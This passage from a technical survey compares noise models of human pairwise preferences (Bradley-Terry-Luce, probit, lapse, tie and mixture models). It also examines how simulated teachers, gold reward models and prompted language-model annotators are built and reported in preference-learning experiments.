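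A constant-error teacher judges close pairs as accurately as distant ones. Under BTL with $\beta = 1$, one comparison of two clips 0.1 points apart gives only about 0.002 bits of information. A learning method that concentrates on close pairs will therefore look better with a constant-error teacher than with a BTL one. The constant-error model also breaks the rule that odds multiply along a chain. The person in the previous section who picked A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.73 each was a constant-error chooser with $p = 0.27$.

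Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the curve $F$ be any cumulative distribution function, and one of his methods fits it to the data together with the scores. Gap sizes can still be recovered if the curve is strictly increasing, because equal choice frequencies then mean equal gaps. For example, if people pick A over B exactly as often as they pick B over C, then A is twice as far from C as B is. With enough options, such comparisons determine the whole scale except for its unit and zero point. Kallus proves a version of this that requires sets of three replies in which every pair can come up for comparison, with gaps of nearly every size. The argument fails for the constant-error model, whose curve is flat except for a jump at zero, so equal frequencies are compatible with gaps of any two sizes.

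### Lapses and ties

A person who sneezes and presses the wrong key is not choosing the option with the highest perceived utility. The usual correction adds a *lapse rate* $\lambda$, the probability that the person answers at random:

$$
P(i \succ j) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R_i - R_j)}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}.
$$

Christiano and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10% in their learning model because they believed human raters have a constant probability of error even when the difference in reward is extreme. The modeled probability of choosing the better clip therefore never exceeds 95%.

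*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that a person first answers by BTL, and then a random event reverses the answer with probability $\varepsilon$. This is equivalent to the lapse model, because a random answer changes the BTL answer only half the time. If $s$ is the BTL probability, reversals give $(1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon(1-s) = (1-2\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon$, which is the lapse formula with $\lambda = 2\varepsilon$. A 10% lapse rate is therefore a 5% reversal rate. Lee and colleagues also reverse some answers in their simulated teachers. When $\beta$ is very large, reversals are the only noise left, and the lapse model becomes the constant-error model.

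Chowdhury and colleagues point out that reversals change the log-odds, so BTL scores can no longer reproduce the choices exactly. Lapses matter mainly when the returns are far apart. With $\beta = 1$, a 10% lapse rate and returns of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.09, which is hardly noticeable. With returns of 10, 5 and 0, they sum to 2.7.

Random lapses also make it harder to learn the shape of the curve. At a gap of 5, a probit chooser who answers at random 1.1% of the time makes 6.7 errors per 1,000, as many as a BTL chooser who never lapses. A tiny lapse rate can therefore hide the difference between the two curves in the region where they differ most.

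A lapse rate mainly helps a learner by limiting the effect of a single careless answer. Suppose the fitted rewards of two clips differ by 10 and one label favors the lower-reward clip. Under plain BTL, that label adds 10 to the loss. With a 10% lapse rate, it adds $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, and a larger gap would barely increase the loss.

BTL also assumes that the person always picks one of the two options. In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed a model in which judges can declare a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain their reasoning: some judges' perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, so the perceived difference has to exceed a threshold $\alpha$ before they express a preference. In terms of BTL strengths $v_i$, with $\nu = e^{\alpha}$,

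$$
P(i \succ j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + \nu v_j}, \qquad
P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,v_i v_j}{(v_i + \nu v_j)(v_j + \nu v_i)}.
$$

The probability of a clear win is the BTL curve shifted to the right by $\alpha$. Davidson (1970) started from Luce's axiom instead. He required that the ratio of wins to losses stay equal to $v_i/v_j$, and that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

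$$
P(i \succ j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j + 2\nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}}, \qquad
P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}}{v_i + v_j + 2\nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}}.
$$

In both models, $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good options tie half the time, so $\nu = 3$ in Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's. If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, Rao and Kupper's model then gives 48% wins for A, 42% ties and 11% wins for B. Davidson's gives 39% wins for A, 47% ties and 14% wins for B.

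What a learner can do with ties depends on whether Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's is right. Many developers discard ties. Under Davidson's model, this only wastes labels, because the remaining answers follow BTL exactly. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining answers have log-odds of 1.47 at a gap of 1 and 2.80 at a gap of 2, so they exaggerate small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Christiano and colleagues' label of $(0.5, 0.5)$ counts a tie as half a win for each clip. Under Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, this gives A a probability of 0.62 at a gap of 1, exactly what BTL predicts at a gap of 0.5. Every gap is halved in this way, and the scores are otherwise correct.

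Cattelan's running example includes ties. Students in Vienna were asked which of two foreign universities they would rather visit, and 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Cattelan fits a threshold model with a normal curve to all 15 pairs of universities. For London and Paris, her estimates imply 61%, 28% and 11%, close to the observed 61%, 30% and 9%. But 22% of the students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, while the fitted model predicts at most 12% ties, which it reaches when two universities are equally attractive. With 303 students, that difference is too large to be chance. One threshold for all pairs is evidently too simple here, and Cattelan notes that some versions of the model let the threshold depend on the objects compared.

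Chen and colleagues tested both tie models as learning models in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Adding pairs of nearly equal quality made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation, and the tie models avoided this decline. However, they used automatic scores to select the ties, so the experiment doesn't show which model describes the ties that people declare.

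### Noise that depends on the question

So far, a gap of 1 has led to the same choice probability for every pair. Thurstone did not think this was true in general, because he expected an ambiguous option to produce widely different impressions on different occasions. His fuller model therefore gives every option its own $\sigma_i$.

Suppose clips A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0. Clip A is confusing to watch, with $\sigma_A = 3$, while B and C are clear, with $\sigma_B = \sigma_C = 0.5$, and all noise is independent. The person picks B over C 92% of the time but A over C only 74% of the time, even though the gap between A and C is twice as large. No noise curve can produce this result, because under any such curve the probability of picking the better clip never falls as the gap grows. The person still picks the better clip more than half the time in every pair.

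Thurstone counted how much data such a model needs. If all pairs share one correlation, $n$ options have $2n - 1$ unknowns after fixing the origin and unit of the scale, and comparing every pair gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations. The model therefore needs at least five options, which give nine unknowns and ten equations. If each pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than equations. But Thurstone saw reasons for the correlation to vary between pairs. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting samples, making the correlation positive, while an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, making it negative.

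Xing lets the noise vary by pair and also adds a bias. In this *attention-scaled model*,

$$
\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j), \qquad \beta_{ij} \ge 0.
$$

The *default* $\eta_{ij}$ is the person's leaning before any evidence about value. The *attention multiplier* $\beta_{ij}$ is a rationality constant specific to one question rather than to the person. If the fluent answer with a subtle falsehood is 5 points worse than the honest answer but the multiplier is 0.1, people pick the honest one 62% of the time, just as they would with a gap of 0.5 points and a multiplier of 1.

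The form of the equation comes from a theory of costly attention that economists call rational inattention. Let $\omega$ be the evidence that a full examination would reveal, for example whether a cited figure is correct, and let $\mu(\omega)$ be the person's prior probability for it. The person settles on a rule $\pi(a \mid \omega)$, the probability of giving answer $a$ when the evidence is $\omega$. An answer has payoff $u(a,\omega)$, and each unit of information costs $\kappa$. The best rule maximises

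$$
\sum_\omega \mu(\omega) \sum_a \pi(a \mid \omega)\left[u(a,\omega) - \kappa \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid \omega)}{\bar\pi(a)}\right],
$$

where $\bar\pi(a) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\pi(a \mid \omega)$ is the overall frequency of answer $a$. The logarithm measures how far the answer depends on the evidence. Someone who never looks has $\pi(a \mid \omega) = \bar\pi(a)$ for all evidence, so every logarithm is zero and the person pays nothing.

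At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to the other must bring no gain. The term in brackets therefore has to be equal for both answers, given the same evidence. Setting the two terms equal and rearranging gives

$$
\ln\frac{\pi(i \mid \omega)}{\pi(j \mid \omega)} = \ln\frac{\bar\pi(i)}{\bar\pi(j)} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\big[u(i,\omega) - u(j,\omega)\big].
$$

The first term on the right is the default, and $1/\kappa$ is the attention multiplier. Costlier information means a smaller multiplier.

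For example, suppose one of two replies is better by 1 point, a labeller has learned that the first reply is better 60% of the time, and $\kappa = 1$. The best rule picks the first reply 72% of the time overall, so the default is $\ln(0.716/0.284) = 0.93$. When the first reply is better, the log-odds are 1.93 and the labeller picks it 87% of the time. When it is worse, the log-odds are $-0.07$ and the labeller picks it 48% of the time. Averaging over the two cases gives the overall rate, $0.6 \times 0.873 + 0.4 \times 0.482 = 0.716$. If the first reply were better more than 73% of the time, reading wouldn't be worth the effort, and the labeller would always pick the first reply.

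The derivation only partly supports the attention-scaled model. It gives the choice probability for one particular state of the evidence, and only when the person sometimes gives each answer. Its default depends only on the prior and the cost, whereas Xing's $\eta_{ij}$ also includes the effects of order and format. Xing therefore describes the theory as a motivation for the equation.

A larger difficulty is that the model can fit any observed log-odds. For any scores and multipliers, the fit is perfect if each default equals the observed log-odds minus $\beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j)$. In a simulation the experimenter sets all these quantities, but a learner needs restrictions on them. Even then, a good fit may mislead. If the multiplier is the same for all pairs and the default is a difference $b_i - b_j$, such as a liking for longer replies, the choices follow BTL exactly, with scores $\beta R_i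 + b_i$. In that example, the learner recovers the sum of value and the liking for length, and can't separate the two from the choices alone.

A bias towards whichever reply comes first is easier to handle, because the experimenter can randomise the order. The bias then favours each reply equally often, but it still flattens the curve. With a bias of 1 towards the first position, a gap of 1 and a multiplier of 1, the better reply wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. The average is 69%, compared with 73% without the bias.

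### Several kinds of people

BTL also assumes one set of scores and one $\beta$ for everybody. A *mixture model* divides people into groups. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the labellers,

$$
P(i \succ j) = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_k (R_i^k - R_j^k)}}.
$$

Pooled choices from different groups of labellers usually don't follow BTL, even if each group does. Suppose all labellers agree that A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but half are careless, with $\beta = 0.5$, and half are careful, with $\beta = 3$. The pooled probability of choosing A over B is $(0.622 + 0.953)/2 = 0.788$, and B over C is the same. The probability of choosing A over C is $(0.731 + 0.998)/2 = 0.864$. The log-odds are 1.31, 1.31 and 1.85. BTL requires the first two to add up to the third, but they exceed it by $1.31 + 1.31 - 1.85 = 0.77$.

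Because everyone in this mixture has the same scores, averaging the two logistic curves produces another noise curve that Kallus's approach would allow. When people's scores differ, the population can have a systematic cycle even though no individual does. Suppose a third of the labellers rank the clips A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, always with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 2$. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, and the probability of A over B is $(0.881 + 0.018 + 0.881)/3 = 0.59$. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

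Thurstone derived his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it safe to pool a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of what they were judging. To find such splits, the analyst needs several answers from each person. If a hundred anonymous labellers each compare the same pair of clips once, their answers give only the fraction who preferred each clip, and many different mixtures of groups could produce that fraction. Cattelan describes models that use repeated answers to sort consumers into groups with separate scores and thresholds.

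### No score at all

Finally, a *general preference model* drops scores and gives every pair its own free probability $p_{ij}$, restricted only by $p_{ji} = 1 - p_{ij}$. It has three free parameters for three clips, where BTL has two, and 4,950 for a hundred replies to a prompt, where BTL has 99. With that many, a learner can't estimate each probability separately and has to predict it from features of both replies.

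If ties are set aside, the table can represent every other model here. It can also represent choices that no score explains, such as those of a person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. But there may then be no best option, and reinforcement learning has no reward to maximise. Xing points to recent work that treats the problem as a game and looks for a *von Neumann winner*, a random choice among the options that wins at least half the time against any single option. In the 90% example, the von Neumann winner is to pick each option a third of the time.

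A cyclic table also does not show what caused it, because mixed populations, uneven attention and genuinely circular preferences can all produce the same entries. Xing shows that uneven attention can do so even when the majority picks the better option in every pair, since the log-odds around a cycle then need not sum to zero.

### The models compared

In the table, a single score means one number per option, shared by all labellers. The extra parameters are those a model has beyond those of BTL with $\beta$ fixed, for $n$ options.

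| Model | BTL assumption dropped | Extra parameters | Single score? | Can choices alone reveal gap sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | None | None | Yes | Yes, up to a common factor |
| Probit | Logistic curve | None | Yes | Yes, up to a common factor |
| Constant error | Fewer errors at larger gaps | Error rate | Yes | No, only the order |
| Unknown noise curve | Known curve | A whole function | Yes | Yes, up to a common factor, if the curve is strictly increasing and the comparisons are varied enough |
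| Lapse | Every answer reflects the scores | Lapse rate | Yes | Yes, but poorly for large gaps |
| Rao and Kupper; Davidson | No ties | Tie parameter | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone with unequal noise | Equal spread | $n - 1$ spreads, plus a correlation if it isn't fixed | Yes | Yes, with enough comparisons per option |
| Attention-scaled | Same noise for every pair, no bias | Two per pair | Yes | No, unless something restricts the defaults and multipliers |
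| Mixture | Everyone alike | Group shares, and scores or a $\beta$ for each group | Only if the groups share values | In general, only with several answers per person |
| General preference | Scores exist | $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities replace $n-1$ scores | No | There are no gaps to recover |

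## How simulated human answers are generated in experiments

A simulated teacher needs a score for each option and a rule that turns two scores into an answer. In control tasks, the score is usually the partial return under the task's reward, which the experimenter can read from the simulator. Chatbot tasks have no such reward, so another trained model has to supply either the score or the answer itself.

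### The error-free teacher

The simplest rule, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is to always pick the clip with the higher partial return. When both clips had the same return, their program marked them as equally good. Such ties happened fairly often in Atari games where points are rare, because many clips of one to two seconds contain no points. Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they were not too common.

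The learner assumed that 10% of answers were random, which was wrong for this teacher but probably harmless. This assumption capped every choice probability at 95%, so each clear answer added at least $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ to the loss, however well the learned reward fit the answers.

Some experiments still use error-free simulated teachers. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used one for their main experiments with simulated robots and used noisy teachers only in a separate robustness test. Lee and colleagues called this kind of evaluation unrealistic in 2021 and built the B-Pref benchmark partly to replace it.

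### B-Pref's teacher, line by line

The B-Pref teacher is a single program with five settings. For each pair of clips, it goes through four steps in this order:

1. *Skip.* If even the better clip has a partial return below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program gives no answer. This imitates a person who sees two clips of a robot lying on the floor and finds nothing to compare.
2. *Tie.* If the two returns differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program returns the label $(0.5, 0.5)$.
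3. *Draw.* Otherwise the program draws a choice from the BTL model, with rationality constant $\beta$ and a discount $\gamma$ for short memory.
4. *Flip.* With probability $\epsilon$, the program reverses the choice it has just drawn.

For clips of $H$ steps, where $r^i_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of clip $i$, the probability in the third step is

$$
P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G^1 - G^2)}}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^i_t .
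$$

Discounting here shrinks earlier rewards, rather than later ones as is usual in reinforcement learning, because people may remember the end of a clip best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last step has a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.006. The last ten steps account for 65% of the total weight.

Suppose one clip earns a point in each of its first 25 steps and another earns a point in each of its last 20. Their partial returns are 25 and 20, but their discounted scores are 0.67 and 8.8. A teacher whose only weakness is a short memory picks the second clip every time, and repeating the question doesn't help because the error isn't random.

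Lee and colleagues define six standard teachers. Each differs from the error-free one, which they call Oracle, in a single setting.

| Teacher | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | adaptive | 0 |
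| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | adaptive |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The appendix of the B-Pref paper gives Mistake an $\epsilon$ of 0. This must be a misprint, since it would make Mistake identical to Oracle.

The two adaptive thresholds follow the agent's progress. If a full run lasts $T$ steps and the current agent earns $\bar R$ per run on average, the threshold is

$$
\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times \bar R ,
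$$

or a tenth of what the agent typically earns in a clip of that length. In the walking task, runs last 1,000 steps and clips 50. The threshold is therefore 1 point when the agent averages 200 per run, and 4.5 points when it averages 900. Two clips with returns of 30 and 32 get a clear answer from the Equal teacher early in training and a tie later on. So if two algorithms improve at different speeds, they face different thresholds at the same point in training, even though the teacher has the same name in both runs.

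Even with a threshold of zero, the program as printed skips any pair in which both returns are negative. In the driving game from the first section, Oracle would skip a pair with returns of −2 and −3. This never happens in B-Pref's own tasks because their rewards are never negative, but anyone who uses the program on a task with penalties has to lower the threshold first.

When two clips have exactly equal returns, the BTL formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, however large $\beta$ is. Lee and colleagues also write the error-free rule separately, and under that rule the second clip is always preferred in an exact tie. The difference hardly matters when rewards vary continuously, but it could matter a great deal in a game where most clips score zero.

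Stoc follows the BTL model, and Mistake is the constant-error model with an error rate of 10%. Equal is a threshold model of ties without noise. Myopic also has no noise, but it compares a different score. None of the six teachers includes a bias towards the first clip, differences between people, or noise that varies between pairs for reasons other than the score gap. Each random answer is independent of all earlier ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher matches real human behaviour exactly, and they suggest combining several weaknesses in one teacher.

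### The same $\beta$ means different noise in different tasks

If one clip earns 0.02 points more than another at each of 50 steps, their returns differ by 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time. If the difference per step is 0.2, the returns differ by 10, and the teacher picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 answers.

Rewards in standard benchmarks differ by about this much. Cao and colleagues list the reward formulas for two popular collections of simulated robot tasks. The maximum reward per step is 1 for the two walking tasks in DeepMind Control and 10 in Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects. The next table shows how a BTL teacher with $\beta = 1$ chooses when one clip is better by 2% of the maximum reward at every step.

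| Tasks and clip length | Difference per step | Gap in return | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control walking tasks, 50 steps | 0.02 | 1 | 27% |
| Meta-World, 25 steps (B-Pref) | 0.2 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Meta-World, 50 steps (Cao and colleagues) | 0.2 | 10 | 0.005% |

If an algorithm works with the BTL teacher in Meta-World but not in the walking tasks, the reason may only be that the teacher was noisier in the walking tasks. Doubling the clip length has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ if the difference in reward per step stays the same. Lee and colleagues used adaptive thresholds for their Skip and Equal teachers because the scale of rewards differs between environments, but they left $\beta$ at 1 for the Stoc teacher in every task.

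The noise also varies within a task. In Meta-World's button-pressing task, an arm that has not reached the button earns at most 2 points per step, and an arm that presses it earns up to 10. A BTL teacher with $\beta = 1$ will almost never be wrong about which of two clips contains a successful press. Most of its errors will be about which of two failed attempts came closer. Its labels are therefore nearly clean for teaching a learner to recognise success, but poor for guiding it at the start of training.

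Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use a simple remedy. Their tasks are setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling vehicles on a motorway, with returns of very different sizes. Before simulating any answers, they multiply each reward by a constant $c$ so that the mean choice probability over a reference set of trajectories is 0.9. This presumably means the probability of choosing the better trajectory, because the average over both orders of every pair would always be 0.5. The constant then solves

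$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,|R_i - R_j|}} = 0.9 ,
$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. For three clips with returns of 2, 1 and 0, the solution is $c \approx 1.84$. The teacher picks the better of two neighbouring clips 86% of the time and the best over the worst 98% of the time. If the returns are 20, 10 and 0, then $c \approx 0.184$ and the choice probabilities are the same as before, so the unit of the reward no longer matters.

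The method fixes the average error rate at 10%, but only on the reference set. The learner in these experiments selects the pairs on which its current estimates disagree most, and the error rate on those pairs could be well above or below 10%. Error rates can also vary widely within the reference set. If half the reference pairs are so lopsided that the teacher never errs on them, it must err on 20% of the others to average 10%.

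In this experiment, the learner asks about imagined trajectories described only by a few summary features, such as the number of critical cases, and the true reward cannot score these. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fit a substitute reward that matches the true reward's ranking of real trajectories as closely as possible, and rescale it. But a ranking doesn't determine the size of the differences between rewards, so the differences that set the teacher's noise depend partly on how the substitute was fitted. The experimenters also ran their method with an error-free teacher, which gives a result that doesn't depend on the rescaling.

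### Errors on close pairs and errors on easy pairs

Sampling labels from a BTL model and flipping labels at random can produce the same number of errors, but on different comparisons. Cao and colleagues, who took both kinds of noise from B-Pref, explain that a BTL teacher is noisy on close comparisons, whereas a flipping teacher corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike.

Suppose half of an experiment's 1,000 questions have a gap of 0.5 points and the other half a gap of 10. A BTL teacher with $\beta = 1$ gives about 189 wrong answers, almost all on the close pairs, and the gaps for those answers add up to about 94 points. A flipping teacher with $\epsilon = 0.189$ gives as many wrong answers, but half of them are on pairs 10 points apart, so the gaps add up to about 990 points. Its labels are far more misleading despite having the same accuracy. Experimenters who want to compare shapes of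 noise therefore have to decide whether to equalise the number of wrong labels or the total reward gap across them.

Cao and colleagues also write that flips create labels "that no reward function can explain". This is true of the flipping teacher's choice frequencies, which no BTL scores can reproduce for three or more clips of different value. It is a little too strong for a single label, since a BTL teacher also sometimes prefers the worse clip.

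### Teachers that compare single actions

In some experiments, the teacher judges one decision instead of a whole clip. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to handle new control tasks after seeing a few comparisons. In one version, the teacher compares two trajectories by their returns, and in the other it compares two possible actions in a given state.

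The immediate reward would be a poor basis for comparing actions, since a step towards a distant goal often earns nothing at first. The teacher therefore uses the *optimal advantage*,

$$
A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).
$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from acting optimally throughout. The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so its size is the regret of that action. Both actions start from the same state, so $V^*$ cancels and the choice probability becomes

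$$
P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a'))}} .
$$

The formulas for actions and for trajectories contain no $\beta$, which is the same as setting it to 1, so the scale problem returns. In one task, the agent searches a dark room, a ten-by-ten grid, for a hidden goal. According to the description, it earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the run ends on arrival or after 100 steps. A successful run therefore scores only 1 point more than a failed one, and with $\beta = 1$ the teacher prefers the failed run 27% of the time.

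Under the task as described, comparisons of single actions would carry no information. No goal is more than 18 moves away, so an optimal agent still has plenty of time to reach it after one wrong move. Every action then has the same expected return of 1, all advantages are zero, and the teacher chooses between actions at random. But Dong and colleagues report that models trained on these labels learned to navigate, so the labels presumably came from a somewhat different reward or included a discount. For example, if the agent earned a point for every step it spent on the goal, a step away from the goal would lower its return by 2 points compared with a step towards it, and the teacher would prefer the correct step 88% of the time instead of 50%.

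In the other task, a robot arm reaches for a point in space, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to that point. Nobody knows the optimal advantage exactly for this task, so Dong and colleagues train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent until it stops improving and use its estimate of $Q^*$ instead. The "true" score behind the labels is therefore learned, and where the estimate is wrong, the labels are wrong in the same direction every time.

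The two kinds of question also differ in how noisy the answers are. Suppose distances are in metres. A trajectory that stays 1 centimetre closer to the target over 150 steps has a return 1.5 points higher, and the teacher prefers it 82% of the time. An action that leaves the hand 1 centimetre further away for the next ten steps lowers the return by 0.1 points, and the teacher prefers the better action 52% of the time. If a learner did worse with step-by-step answers under these conditions, the extra noise alone could explain it.

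### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a reward model with six billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons and made it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They wanted to see how far one can optimise a chatbot against an imperfect reward model before its replies get worse according to the gold model.

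The labels always favoured the reply with the higher gold score, so this was the error-free teacher again. But a gold reward model also provides a natural noise level. If it was trained with the BTL loss, the differences between its scores estimate the log-odds of human choices. Drawing answers with $\beta = 1$ then makes each reply win about as often as the model predicts it would among human labellers. The higher-scoring reply is chosen 51% of the time when the score difference is 0.04 and 99% of the time when it is 4.6, whereas the error-free teacher always chooses it in both cases.

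Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on efficient exploration, described in the first section, draw answers from a gold model in this way. Their simulated teacher avoids the robot tasks' problem of arbitrary units by assuming the BTL curve twice, once when the gold model learned from people and again when it answers in their place. If human errors do not follow that curve, the first fit has already distorted the gaps between the gold model's scores. Those scores may also be poor for replies unlike any in the gold model's training data, and a chatbot tends to produce such replies under optimisation.

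Treating a trained model as the truth also means counting its mistakes as correct answers. If the gold model has learned to favor long replies, a learner that also favors them gets a higher score. This is fine for measuring how well one model can recover another's preferences, but it is a problem when the experimenter wants to conclude that people would like the result.

A *trained preference model* takes both replies as input and outputs the probability that a person would choose the first, without needing a score for each. Like the general preference model of the previous section, it can represent cycles, so it can generate labels that no reward function can explain. Its output may also change when the replies are swapped. An experimenter can remove this effect by averaging over both orders, or keep it as a crude imitation of human position bias.

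### Prompted language models as annotators

An experimenter can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model which of two replies is better. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li, Taori and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example, simulated annotators with a pool of 13 combinations of commercial language models and prompts. It also reversed 25% of the answers at random to make the training labels as variable as human ones.

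This much noise is equivalent to a lapse rate of 50%. Even if the whole pool agrees that one reply is better, the label favours it only 75% of the time. A learner that assumes BTL would infer a score gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ from this, and no pair could have a larger gap, however much the replies differ in quality.

Dubois and colleagues found that, before the random reversals were added, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of human annotators on about 65% of pairs, while individual people agreed with the majority of the others on about 66%. They also trained chatbots with several methods, and the methods ranked in almost the same order under simulated and human feedback. The second check is more useful for research on methods because it tests the conclusion a researcher would draw from the simulation.

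Agreement rate alone is a weak test of a simulated annotator. Suppose 78% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability $0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 0.66$, while a program that always answers A agrees with a random person 78% of the time. The program agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, but it imitates them poorly because it never gives the answer that 22% of them would give. Randomly flipping some of a simulated annotator's answers can therefore lower its agreement with people and still make it a better substitute for them.

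Language models are far more capable now, but experiments use them in much the same way. Besides their formula-based teachers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to compare the imagined trajectories. The model gets a written description of the task's goals and answers each question three times, and the majority answer becomes the label. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the model misinterprets the goals, it will probably make the same mistake in all three answers.

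Voting also changes the noise curve. If single answers followed BTL exactly, majorities of three would have log-odds of 1.53 at a gap of 1 and 3.20, more than twice as much, at a gap of 2, so the votes would no longer follow BTL. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't assume BTL for these labels, arguing that it was developed for human behaviour. They treat the language model's answers as free of errors, and the learner looks for feature weights that satisfy every answer at once. There is good reason to take a vote, because in the version they print, no solution exists if the answers contradict each other.

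They tested two kinds of written description. The more detailed kind, which another language model wrote from the code of the true reward, specifies how to weigh outcomes against each other. In the pandemic task, for instance, an extra 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown. The other kind, which resembles what a careful official might write, lists few critical cases, loose restrictions and stable rules as goals but leaves the labeller to guess their relative weights. A labeller that guesses wrong may apply the same wrong weights in every comparison, so the resulting errors are not noise in the sense used by models with a single true score.

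Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of trajectories matched the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the detailed description, rewards learned from the language model's labels scored 0.84 and 0.95 on two versions of the insulin task, but only 0.32 on one version of the pandemic task. Rewards learned from 2,000 draws from the noisy BTL formula scored 0.74, 0.71 and 0.73, respectively. The language model's labels therefore gave better results on the insulin task and much worse results on the pandemic task, but the learner's assumptions also differed between the two sets of runs, so the gap isn't due to the labels alone.

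This measurement checks the labeller against a reward the experimenters already had, not against people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave a study with human labellers to future work, and are unsure whether people could judge imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible. Dong and colleagues report a pilot study in which language models could identify the preferred trajectories in their benchmarks, but this also measures agreement with a known objective.

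Cao and colleagues also had five human volunteers answer 400 questions per training run about a robot arm opening a window, and the new method still learned faster than the older one. The screen displayed each clip's return above it as a reference, which should have pushed the volunteers towards the answers of an error-free teacher. But Cao and colleagues show one such comparison in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return. A clip that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to a person watching it. The example is an illustration rather than a measured rate, but no value of $\beta$ would reproduce it, because a BTL teacher never picks the lower-return clip more than half the time.

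### What a paper should report about its simulated teacher

The name of a choice model and a value of $\beta$ are not enough to reconstruct a teacher. A reader who wants to interpret the results needs at least the following:

- The score that the teacher compares and its units. The paper should state whether this is a return, a discounted return or an advantage, how long the clips are, and whether the score is exact or an estimate from another trained model.
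- The full rule, including what happens in exact ties and whether skipped questions count towards the budget. In B-Pref's printed training loop, they do.
- The share of answers that contradicted the score, on the questions the learner really asked. Lee and colleagues found that their Equal teacher declared more ties when the learner chose questions it was uncertain about. For the same reason, a BTL teacher is likely to make more errors on such questions than on random ones.
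- The same share broken down by the size of the gap. This shows whether the errors fall on close pairs or on easy ones.
- The learner's own choice model, and whether the teacher also grades the final policy.
- For a language model, its exact version, the prompt, the number of answers per question and how they were combined, and whether the order of the options was random. Agreement with people means little without the agreement between people on the same questions.

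Published code is valuable here because some printed formulas contain errors. Besides the misprint in B-Pref's appendix, Cao and colleagues' printed formula for their BTL teacher swaps the two clips, and would favour the worse one if used as written.

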